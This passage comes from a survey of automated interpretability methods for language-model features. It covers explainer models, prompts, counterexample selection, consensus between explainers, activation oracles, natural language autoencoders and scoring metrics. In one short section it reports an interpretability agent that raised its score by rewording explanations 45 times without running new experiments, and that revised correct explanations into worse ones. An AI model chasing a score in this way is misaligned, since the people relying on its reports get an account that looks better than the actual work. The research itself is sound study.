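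Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system in which an AI agent tests each candidate explanation. The agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched prompts that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the explanation if the predictions fail. One feature's original explanation, written from its strongest examples, described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French in that setting. The original explanation had left out the language, an error that testing the same sentences in English would reveal.

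Their overall results are weaker evidence for near misses than the French example. A revised explanation ranked above the original for 79 per cent of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the revisions, 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. But the system produced up to four revisions for each original. With four revisions, one of them would rank first 80 per cent of the time if all five explanations were equally good and ranked at random.

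Van der Ben and colleagues credit Paulo and colleagues with showing that non-activating examples make explanations more sensitive and less specific. The published tables compare different ways of choosing activating examples, and non-activating passages appear only in the scoring, so the tables do not compare explanations made with and without non-activating examples.

### Whether a new corpus should change the explanation

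Researchers knew about the problem of corpus choice before automated pipelines existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google. Judging by its strongest examples, a neuron seemed to stand for one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The same happened with combinations of neurons. The researchers attributed this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow slice of possible English sentences that any ordinary corpus covers. They advised testing an explanation on several datasets.

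Feature 4,127 would produce the same illusion. Its strongest examples would be about tides in a sailing magazine and about share prices in a financial newspaper. An analyst who used only one of these sources would find an explanation that fit the examples and have no reason to doubt it.

SAE features, which were meant to have clearer meanings, can also look better explained than they are. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features that stayed inactive on new text written to activate them, even though their explanations scored above 0.9. For three of them, the reason may be that the new passages had no text before the trigger words. The other five are harder to account for, but perhaps their activating examples shared something else that the explanations left out.

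If a new corpus changes the explanation, one common interpretation is that the feature is tied to a domain, so the change is real information about it. Paulo and colleagues have some evidence that such features exist. They kept the passages at 256 tokens but replaced their usual web text with the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data. Only 1 per cent of features were then never active, and the share active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens fell from 30 to 15 per cent. In a smaller dictionary for the same model, with about 16,000 features, only around 10 per cent were that rare even on the usual web text. Paulo and colleagues infer that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to particular datasets. However, the features that were active were about equally easy to explain on either corpus.

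The other interpretation is that the change is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues take the disagreement between scores on the Pile and C4 as evidence of this, but the Pile is less like ordinary web text than they suggest, since it also contains scientific papers, court opinions and computer code. Only the scores disagreed, while the wording of the explanations stayed similar by the automatic measures they used. They also sampled only 320,000 tokens from each corpus, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used. A feature active once in every 100,000 tokens would appear about three times in such a sample, so two samples from the same corpus could easily give different results. Scores also varied a great deal when van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples within the Pile, so the disagreement with C4 may have little to do with the corpus.

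An analyst could tell the two interpretations apart by taking two independent samples from each corpus, generating an explanation from each sample, and testing all four explanations on new passages from both corpora. If the feature is tied to a domain, the two explanations from the same corpus should be similar, and each should predict activations better in its own corpus than in the other. If the differences are noise, explanations from two samples of the same corpus should differ about as much as explanations from different corpora.

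Feature 4,127 would pass the test for a domain-specific feature, because one explanation works in the sailing magazine and another works in the newspaper. But "things that rise and fall" would work in both. Before concluding that the feature has a separate meaning in each domain, the analyst should also test a broader explanation, written from examples from both sources. Using only the strongest examples from the pooled corpora would not produce a broader explanation, because all of them would be about tides.

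## Which model writes the explanation, and under what prompt

Once the analyst has chosen the passages, an explainer model describes what they have in common. Different models may describe the same passages differently, and so may the same model under different prompts. The choice of model and prompt has little effect on average scores, unless the explainer is a very small model. It matters more for individual features, and most for newer methods that turn activations directly into text.

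### Larger models and human explainers

Paulo and colleagues compared explanations from a small and a large Llama 3.1 model (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from people, who explained only 100 features. The median scores were:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
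| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The small model was clearly worse. The other three scored almost the same on fuzzing and detection, although people did better on simulation. Paulo and colleagues had tuned their prompt for Llama 70B and suggest that Claude might have done better with a prompt tuned for it. Llama 70B was also their usual scorer, which may have raised the scores of explanations written in its style.

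Puri and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with six explainers. One of their measures, clarity, is high when text written to match an explanation activates the feature strongly. Average clarity rose from 0.39 with a 1-billion-parameter Llama to 0.51 with a 3-billion-parameter one, partly because the smallest model often failed to answer in the required format. It was 0.54 with Llama 70B and 0.61 with GPT-4o. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the explainer, mean detection scores stayed almost the same, but the ranking of features changed.

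A comparison with a newer model gave a very different result for human-written explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write and score explanations of 27 features with EleutherAI's delphi library, and had interpretability researchers explain the same features. The researchers' explanations averaged 58 per cent on detection, while the model's averaged 85 per cent.

The human explanations probably scored lower because Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to cover edge cases, weak activations and any effect the feature had on the model's output. For one feature, the explainer model wrote only "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human explanations were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. If so, the instructions an explainer follows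 can matter more than whether the explainer is a person or a model.

### What goes into the prompt

Most prompts include worked examples, each with a few marked passages and a sample answer. One example from Paulo and colleagues marks phrases such as "over the moon" and gives the answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". One from Puri and colleagues gives the answer "Presence of the word 'all'". These answers show the explainer the format, but they probably also suggest how broad an explanation should be, since the first describes a theme and a tone and the second only identifies a shared word.

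Puri and colleagues varied the number of worked examples in the prompt from none to 20. Clarity rose from 0.53 to 0.61, about as much as it did from switching from Llama 70B to GPT-4o. Most of the gain came from the first five examples. Using 20 raised the cost from $2.13 to $5.09 per thousand features, which is still cheap, so an analyst might improve explanations as much by adding examples as by paying for a larger model.

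How the prompt marks activations matters less. When Paulo and colleagues left the activation values out of their prompt, the median fuzzing and detection scores fell by only 0.01. Puri and colleagues compared curly brackets, with extra brackets for strong activations, with a list of words and their values from 0 to 10. The list raised clarity slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59, and purity from 0.69 to 0.72 for SAE features. They note that this result contradicts earlier research. With effects this small, either format seems defensible.

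Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not help either. In Paulo and colleagues' test with Llama 70B, the fuzzing score stayed at 0.76, the detection score fell by 0.01 and the embedding score fell from 0.68 to 0.65. The explanations also took much longer to produce. Models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

Other instructions could change the content of an explanation more directly. Puri and colleagues tell the explainer to focus on the marked tokens and ignore the wider sentence unless absolutely necessary, while Paulo and colleagues ask more generally for patterns in the text. The first instruction makes "the word stop" a more likely explanation of the earlier "stop" feature, even though that feature depends on the preceding word. Puri and colleagues kept this instruction in every prompt they compared, so its effect is unknown.

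Prompts also differ in whether they allow the explainer to give no explanation. Puri and colleagues tell it to return "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the passages have no coherent theme, while Paulo and colleagues require an explanation on the last line. Their explainer's vague sentence about prepositions and articles for the food feature, described earlier, is the sort of output an explainer may produce when it finds no pattern but still has to write an explanation.

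If the explainer can decline, the analyst has to decide what to do with the features it leaves unexplained. Suppose 80 features in a dictionary of 100 have a clear pattern and score 0.8, and the other 20 have none and score 0.5. The average is 0.74 if every feature gets an explanation, but 0.80 if the explainer declines the 20 and the analyst drops them. A comparison between dictionaries could therefore favour the one with more unexplainable features. Reporting the share of refusals next to the average would let readers see this.

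Decoding settings affect whether a rerun gives the same explanation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses greedy decoding, in which the explainer always picks the most probable next token, so a rerun with the same passages should produce the same explanation. But this repeatability doesn't show whether other explanations were almost as probable.

### Short labels that fit many features

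Analysts usually want short explanations. Paulo and colleagues ask for "short and concise" ones, Puri and colleagues ask for "very few words", and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* asks for one sentence of at most 120 tokens. Short explanations are easier to read but leave less room for what distinguishes a feature from similar ones.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measured how often different features share a label. It used 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The labels averaged 2.98 words. Only 235 were distinct, and 82.1 per cent of features shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features across many layers and components of the models.

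McCann also calculated how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number with label $a$, the information in bits is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a .$$

The first term is the information needed to identify one feature, and the second is the average uncertainty left after reading its label. For example, identifying one of eight features takes 3 bits. If four of them share the label "plural nouns" and the other four each have a unique label, the remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac48\log_2 4 = 1$ bit, so a label provides 2 of the 3 bits on average.

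Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.5 bits, and a label provides 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely features. Even if annotators had used all 235 labels equally often, a label could have provided at most $\log_2 235 \approx 7.9$ bits. A length limit lowers this maximum because it leaves fewer sensible labels. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, each of the 235 labels would have to cover about 70 features on average.

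The annotators' notes suggest that short labels left out real differences between features. For features labelled "plural nouns", the notes include "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages", which a longer label could have included. However, McCann did not compare labels of different lengths, and some of the overlap comes from the choice of features. Many of the most common labels are about singular and plural nouns or verbs, so a random selection of features would probably share labels less often.

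People wrote all these labels. McCann did not measure overlap between machine-written ones but expects it to be worse, because automated explainers see less evidence and use a narrower range of descriptions. That is plausible, but machine explanations are often much longer than three words, so exact repeats may be rarer. One explanation that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined used 89 words when 14 would have been enough. Longer explanations can still be too vague to separate two features, and counting identical labels would miss this.

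An explanation can get a high detection score without distinguishing its feature from similar ones. If "plural nouns" correctly describes two features that are active on the same test passages, it gets the same score for both. McCann proposes testing each explanation on pairs of passages, one that activates only the feature in question and one that activates only a similar feature. An explanation that fits both passages equally well would score about 0.5. This test would show whether a longer explanation distinguishes the feature better than a shorter one.

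### Explainers that read activations directly

Some newer explainers don't use passages. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted a feature's direction into the explainer as though it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's existing Neuronpedia explanation. They tested it on 1,550 features of Llama 3.1 8B held out from training. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how closely each new explanation matched the existing one.

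Li and colleagues trained models to explain the SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model from another family, and 63.9 for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But when they first trained a layer to translate the small Llama model's activations into the large one's format, the large model's score rose to 74.1, and both Llama models scored about 45 on simulation. Much of the original gap on SAE features therefore came from incompatible formats, though the small model kept a clear lead on whole activations.

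On simulation, the trained explainer slightly outperformed the Neuronpedia explanations it was trained on, which scored 43.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in those explanations. The explainer may still have learned any consistent patterns in them, such as describing only the strongest activations. Training preserves the effects of the earlier analyst's choices of passages and prompt but makes them harder to see.

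The results of an untrained version of the method depend heavily on how much the analyst scales up the inserted direction, so Li and colleagues tried five scales and reported the best explanation for each feature. Even then, this version scored only 40.1 with the judge.

Activation oracles are similar, but the analyst can ask them any question about an activation. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested how much the wording of the question matters. Jo asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and it usually chose to walk, even though the car has to be there. Jo then took activations from 16 answers, at the point where the model recommended walking, and asked an oracle about them. These activations came from the words of the recommendation itself, so the question should have been easy for a working oracle.

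| Question to the oracle | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 of 16 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 of 16 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 of 16 |

Only the question changed. The oracle had no general preference for "walk" that would let it guess correctly on the last version, since it answered "drive" 19 times out of 23 on unrelated text. The sample is small and covers one model and one task, but a gap between 2 and 11 is hard to dismiss. An analyst who tried only the first question might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer. Oracles also differ in accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026) tested four on finding a secret word that only the activations could reveal, and their accuracy ranged from 17 to 65 per cent.

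Jo also nearly drew a false conclusion because of a length limit. With at most 1,024 tokens per answer, Qwen3 seemed to make the mistake less often when it reasoned first, but many of its answers had been cut off before they reached a recommendation. The apparent benefit disappeared when the limit was 4,096 tokens. The same could happen with an explainer that reasons before it writes.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) explain activations without needing passages or questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a text $z$, and a second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the text alone. Training both models to minimise $\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\|^2$, where $\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)$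 is the reconstruction, rewards texts that carry a lot of information about the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the explanations also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation, not that the text is true. If the verbalizer always wrote "dogs" for activations about tides, the reconstructor could learn to translate "dogs" back into the right activation.

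*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this possibility by changing the explanations that training starts from. Claude wrote deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs, and an NLA was trained from them. It ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as an NLA that had started from sensible guesses, yet 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Even with the sensible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during training. If larger models behave the same way, the text depends heavily on how the analyst starts the training, and the reconstruction score barely shows this.

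Explanations also depend on how long the model that writes them is trained. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, kept the gains while adding fewer such details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured performance on tasks such as detecting when a hint had misled a model. Performance improved on every task early in training but later declined on some.

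Comparing the texts for neighbouring tokens is a partial check. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports earlier findings that claims recurring across adjacent tokens are more reliable than those appearing once, and that general themes are more often supported than specific details. Checking for recurrence helps filter out random inventions, but it would not expose an NLA that made the same mistake consistently, such as always calling tides "dogs".

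### Agents that test and revise

Agents that run their own experiments should depend less on the first set of passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools to write test sentences, look at weak activations and steer the model under study. For one feature, the ordinary delphi explanation was the word "on", while the agent correctly identified words related to television.

But the agent's explanations averaged 81.6 per cent over the 27 features, compared with 83.8 per cent for delphi's single attempt. In several runs it found a correct explanation and then revised it into a worse one. In another it tried 45 rewordings without running more experiments, and raised the score by 2 per cent. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations became more like delphi's, because those scored well. It rarely used steering, which could have revealed the feature's effects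 on the model's output but did not improve the score.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. They distilled reusable skills from the agent's successful revisions. With these skills, the share of new features that passed the tests for both input and output rose from 58 to 92 per cent. Agents can thus be very sensitive to their guidance, so an analyst who reports an agent's result should also report its instructions and the score it was optimising.

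### When several explainers agree

If no single explainer is reliable, an analyst could use several and trust the explanations they agree on. Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, partly takes this approach. For each of 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, it collects explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It scores each explanation by fuzzing, detection and embedding, then helps a person decide whether the feature is well explained and, if not, what went wrong.

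DECODE measures agreement by splitting the explanations into phrases and grouping those with similar meanings. Suppose Llama describes feature 4,127 as "sea tides", GPT as "tides" and "coastal navigation", and Gemini as "ocean tides" and "changing prices". Each explainer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. The phrases about tides have a combined weight of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, and they count in full because all three explainers contributed. The other two phrases are not counted because each came from only one explainer. Dividing 2 by 3, the number of explainers, gives a consensus score of 0.67.

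Three experts used the system for about two hours each. They assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and classifiers trained on their judgements labelled the rest. In the results, 45 to 51 per cent of features were classed as well explained, 43 to 46 per cent as having no coherent pattern, and only 5 to 9 per cent as having a pattern the explainers had missed. On these figures, a better explainer would fix only a minority of the failures. But the experts saw only a few short passages per feature, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features with several meanings, or whose role lies in the output, may need their own category.

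The labels for individual features were much less reliable than the overall picture. Kim and colleagues compared them with one author's judgements, made with help from Claude Opus 4.8, on the 233 features that the experts had labelled by hand. They measured accuracy with macro-F1, which weights each category equally and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifiers' labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Simple rules based mainly on the automated scores reached 0.36. These rules recognised only 10 per cent of the features with no coherent pattern and classed 58 per cent of those features as well explained.

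Combining the three experts' results raised macro-F1 to 0.62, from about 0.4 for each expert's full set of labels. Most of the improvement came from replacing classifier labels with another expert's hand-made ones, which produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added nine.

None of this directly tests whether explanations are more often true when the explainers agree. Kim and colleagues used the same three explainers throughout and did not measure how the diagnoses would change with others. The explainers' inputs also differed. Llama received 20 passages from across the activation range, while the GPT and Gemini explanations were existing ones from Neuronpedia. Disagreement could therefore come from the passages or prompts as well as the models.

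Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share biases. Suppose each of three explainers is right 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and all three are wrong with probability $0.3^3 = 0.027$, so a unanimous answer is right 93 per cent of the time. If they always make mistakes together, every answer is unanimous but still right only 70 per cent of the time. Real explainers fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires features whose correct explanations are known.

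Explainers probably share some mistakes, because language models learn from much of the same text and often see the same passages, those that activate a feature most strongly. Puri and colleagues suggest one likely bias, which is that a model may mention the language a feature responds to only when it isn't English. Three explainers could then all describe a feature for a concept in English as the concept itself, leaving out "in English".

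A consensus can also influence the people who check it. One of the experts read the shared phrases before the passages. For a feature whose consensus was "missing", this expert looked for that idea, found few examples and rejected the explanation. The expert reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", and reversed two other judgements in a similar way. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the evidence before the consensus.

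Agreement between explainer models is better evidence when they have different information or can run their own tests. If three explainers given only English passages all explain a feature as responding to apologies, a fourth given the same passages will probably do the same. Running a few French and Spanish apologies through the model under study would show whether the feature responds only to apologies in English.

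## How the explanation is scored

An explanation can be too broad or too narrow. Scores differ in how heavily they penalise each mistake, so two sensible scores can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the simplest version of feature 4,127, which is active only on passages about sea tides, has two flawed explanations. "The sea and the coast" is too broad, and "the word 'tide'" is too narrow. A scorer applies both to eight passages.

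| Passage | Feature value | Fits "the sea and the coast" | Fits "the word 'tide'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boats lay on the mud until the tide came back | 9.1 | yes | yes |
| you can cross for two hours either side of low water | 7.4 | yes | no |
| the ebb had already begun when they cast off | 6.8 | yes | no |
| gulls followed the ferry out of the harbour | 0 | yes | no |
| the children built a castle on the beach | 0 | yes | no |
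| simmer the sauce for ten minutes | 0 | no | no |
| the court adjourned until Monday | 0 | no | no |
| she tuned the piano twice a year | 0 | no | no |

The broad explanation scores higher on detection. It matches all three activating passages and rules out three of the five others, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.80. The narrow explanation matches one of the three activating passages and rules out all five others, so its balanced accuracy is (0.33 + 1)/2 = 0.67.

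The narrow explanation scores higher on purity. The only passage it fits has the highest feature value, so its purity is 1.00, the maximum. The broad explanation fits five passages, but two of them have a feature value of zero, the same as the unrelated passages, so its purity is $\tfrac35\times1+\tfrac25\times\tfrac58=0.85$.

The correct explanation, "sea tides", would get 1.00 on both scores, so the conflict arises only between imperfect explanations. Purity favours narrow explanations only if they cover the strongest activations. "The word 'ebb'" fits only the third-ranked passage, so its purity would be 0.33. An explainer tends to write the kind of narrow explanation that purity favours when it is given only the strongest examples.

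### Which passages serve as counterexamples

The analyst can reverse the detection result by choosing different inactive passages, without changing the explanations or the formula. If all five inactive passages were about the coast, the broad explanation's detection score would drop from 0.80 to 0.50, below the narrow one's 0.67. If none of them were, the score would rise to 1.00.

Random text gives results close to the second case because it contains few near misses. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten random inactive sentences per feature. If one sentence in a hundred is about the coast, ten random sentences will include none about it 90 per cent of the time, and the broad explanation will look perfect. EleutherAI acknowledged in 2024 that random counterexamples are a weak test, and expected this to matter more as larger dictionaries produce more specific features.

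One remedy is to use passages that activate a neighbour, a feature with a similar direction in the SAE. EleutherAI tried this but did not fully account for passages that activate both features, which are not counterexamples. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also select by similarity, but they look for sentences that resemble the activating ones and do not activate the feature. They report that these close negatives are better at refuting wrong explanations and expose biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. They also had more success with explanations that list a feature's components separately and that the explainer refines through a branching series of revisions.

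Near misses seem clearly better than random text for catching broad explanations, but the analyst has to choose how near they should be. Detection scores from two papers are not comparable if one used harder counterexamples. Taking counterexamples from neighbouring features could also bias a comparison between dictionaries, since a large dictionary has more near-duplicates and so gets a harder test. An analyst can avoid this by using the same pool of passages for both dictionaries. Using only near misses to measure purity would be a mistake. If five coastal passages were the only inactive ones, every passage in the table would fit "the sea and the coast", and the explanation's purity would be 1.00 whatever the feature did.

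Another option is to have a language model write passages that fit the explanation, then check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia explains as web development instructions. Text written from that explanation didn't activate the feature, but text written from a narrower explanation, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. In another case the existing explanation was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These examples showcase a new explainer, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. Generated text also has the opposite weakness from random text, because it doesn't test cases the explanation leaves out. For the "stop" feature described earlier, text written from the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the feature every time, but the test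 wouldn't reveal that the explanation omits "won't".

### Which model does the scoring

A weak scorer can make a good explanation look bad. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar scores on those two tasks, but Claude gave higher simulation scores on average, presumably because simulation is harder and leaves a better model more room to improve. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate, and suggested estimating a calibration curve to convert one scorer's results to another's. That would correct a general shift in scores, but not the errors of a scorer that is especially bad at judging code.

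For purity, the scorer rates passages 0, 1 or 2, and models disagree about the ratings. Puri and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on about 288,000 ratings. The table gives the percentage of passages on which each model agreed with GPT-4o.

| Scorer | GPT-4o gave 0 | GPT-4o gave 1 | GPT-4o gave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
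| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |

The high figures in the first column still leave many disagreements, because GPT-4o gave a 0 to 243,233 passages and a 2 to only 19,716. GPT-4o mini disagreed with 6.6 per cent of the zeros, or about 16,000 passages, which is slightly more than the 15,600 that both models rated 2. Purity ignores any of these 16,000 that GPT-4o mini rated 1, but counts any that it rated 2 as full examples of the concept. Two scorers could therefore calculate purity from quite different sets of passages.

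Newer models would probably agree more often on clear cases. A better model would help less with partial matches, because whether "a rising tide of complaints" partly expresses "sea tides" depends on what the analyst means by the explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 30 per cent of OpenAI's neuron explanations contained "related to". An explanation such as "pizza and related food items" could include all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, and each scorer has to interpret it independently.

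### Whole passages or single tokens

Detection scores an explanation on passages, while fuzzing and simulation score it on tokens. Suppose the "stop" feature has the explanation "the word 'stop'". If a fuzzing test marks either the right word or a random wrong one in activating passages, a scorer could get every item right, because the right word is always "stop". In detection, the same explanation would lead the scorer to wrongly label every inactive passage containing "stop" as activating. Paulo and colleagues describe high fuzzing scores and lower detection scores for explanations that identify the token but not its context, especially when the token is common. An explanation such as "someone refuses to give up" could score higher on detection than on fuzzing, since it might pick out the right passages without indicating which word matters.

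They recommend using both scores for this reason, but the scorer can also cause the two to differ. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, detection and fuzzing scores did not correlate at all on explanations written from randomly sampled examples. The scorer handled correctly marked passages well but rejected almost none of the wrongly marked ones, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens. A fuzzing score from such a scorer mostly reflects its tendency to accept any marking.

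Paulo and colleagues also compared their scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and 0.34 and 0.32 for two scores that need less compute. With only 81 explanations, the gap between 0.69 and 0.59 could easily be due to chance. Raters judged how well an explanation described a given passage, on a scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. The scale had no rating for explanations that would fit too many other passages, so high agreement with these ratings is weak evidence that a score can detect overly broad explanations.

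### Activations or effects

All these scores test explanations of what makes a feature active. An analyst who wants to steer a model needs to know how the feature affects the output. Huang and colleagues showed early on that an explanation can score well on activations without helping to predict that effect.

One study tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose OpenAI explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. In the observational half of the study, 64 per cent of the test cases that fitted an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the cases that did activate it. The harmonic mean of those two rates, F1, averaged 0.56. The correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

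They explained the gap with the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score used five strongly activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the five random passages does, so the wrong explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

The other half of Huang and colleagues' study used interventions. While GPT-2 XL processed "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's value with the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron encodes the year, the model should then answer 2001. On most tasks, intervening on groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept changed the output about as often as intervening on random groups. Groups chosen because their activations correlated with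 the relevant tokens did much better, so useful neurons existed but the explanations had failed to identify them. However, the researchers never found a single neuron that could change the answer by itself, so neurons may have been the wrong unit to explain.

Later work applied the same idea to SAE features. Paulo and colleagues increase a feature's value while the model writes, then ask whether the resulting text makes the explanation more probable. If $z$ is the explanation, $i$ is text written with the intervention and $g$ is text written without it, the intervention score is

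$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid g)\right],$$

where the scorer model supplies the probabilities. The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature in a comparison, because a strong enough push can make the model repeat one word, which is easy to explain. For features from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, this score had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing. Features with poor fuzzing scores were, on average, a little easier to explain by their effects. Each score used its own set of explanations, so the result is about which features are explainable in which way, rather than two verdicts on one explanation.

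Detection gives misleading scores for features like the reputation feature described earlier, even when the explanation is accurate. EleutherAI found a similar feature that made words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. In a detection test, a scorer given the explanation "promotes gendered pronouns" would have to guess when the model under study was about to write a pronoun.

A stricter test replaces the real activations with ones predicted from explanations while the model runs. If the explanations were complete, the model would work nearly as well as before. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that an earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results. Another approach intervenes on the input instead of the feature. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) insert particular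 tokens into text and have a language model search for counterexamples, to find out whether supposed "reasoning" features merely respond to surface cues. This tests causally what activates a feature, but not how the feature affects the output.

### FADE's four metrics

Puri and colleagues gave FADE four metrics because they believe no single number is enough to diagnose a bad explanation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since reused all four.

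| Metric | What FADE compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | activations on text written to fit the explanation and on random text | the explanation is wrong or too imprecise to produce activating text |
| Responsiveness | activations on natural passages that fit the explanation and on ones that don't | passages that fit activate the feature no more than others |
| Purity | the same passages, ranked by activation | the feature is also strongly active on other things |
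| Faithfulness | how often the concept appears in the output as the feature's value changes | changing the feature does not produce more of the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness both equal $|2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1|$, where AUC is the chance that a passage fitting the explanation activates the feature more than one that doesn't. Because of the absolute value, a feature that is consistently less active on its supposed concept also scores well. Faithfulness is

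$$\frac{\max\left(\max_f R_f-R_0,\;0\right)}{1-R_0},$$

where $R_0$ is the share of outputs that express the concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_f$ is the share at strength $f$. If the share rises from 10 per cent to at most 37 per cent, faithfulness is 0.27/0.9 = 0.3.

The metrics are most useful in combination. One feature responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". It scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, probably because FADE takes many of its natural passages from the feature's strongest activations, where "belt" is part of the idiom, while a model asked to write about belts writes about clothing. Another feature responds to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered its clarity and purity. A third feature had a far too broad explanation and scored low on responsiveness and purity.

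A low faithfulness score is the hardest to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong or may correctly describe what activates a feature that has a different effect. A feature that suppresses a concept also scores low, because the formula counts only increases. Average faithfulness was about 0.17 for the SAE features and 0.01 for neurons, so low scores are normal.

In FADE's results, a higher score on one measure sometimes came with a lower score on another. Puri and colleagues compared four explanation methods. The method that explains a feature by the words its direction makes more likely in the output had the best faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for the others) and the worst clarity (0.38, against 0.57 for their own method). In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, the tenth of features with the best simulation scores had only marginally higher clarity and responsiveness than the full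 sample, and lower purity.

### Sanity checks on the scores themselves

If scores disagree this much, some of them may be poor measures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested this by rewriting 19 earlier evaluation methods in a common form. Every method compares two lists with one entry per input. The list $a_k$ contains the unit's activations, and $c_t$ records how well the explanation $t$ fits each input. A score is a function $s(a_k,c_t)$, so one can change the formula while keeping the data fixed.

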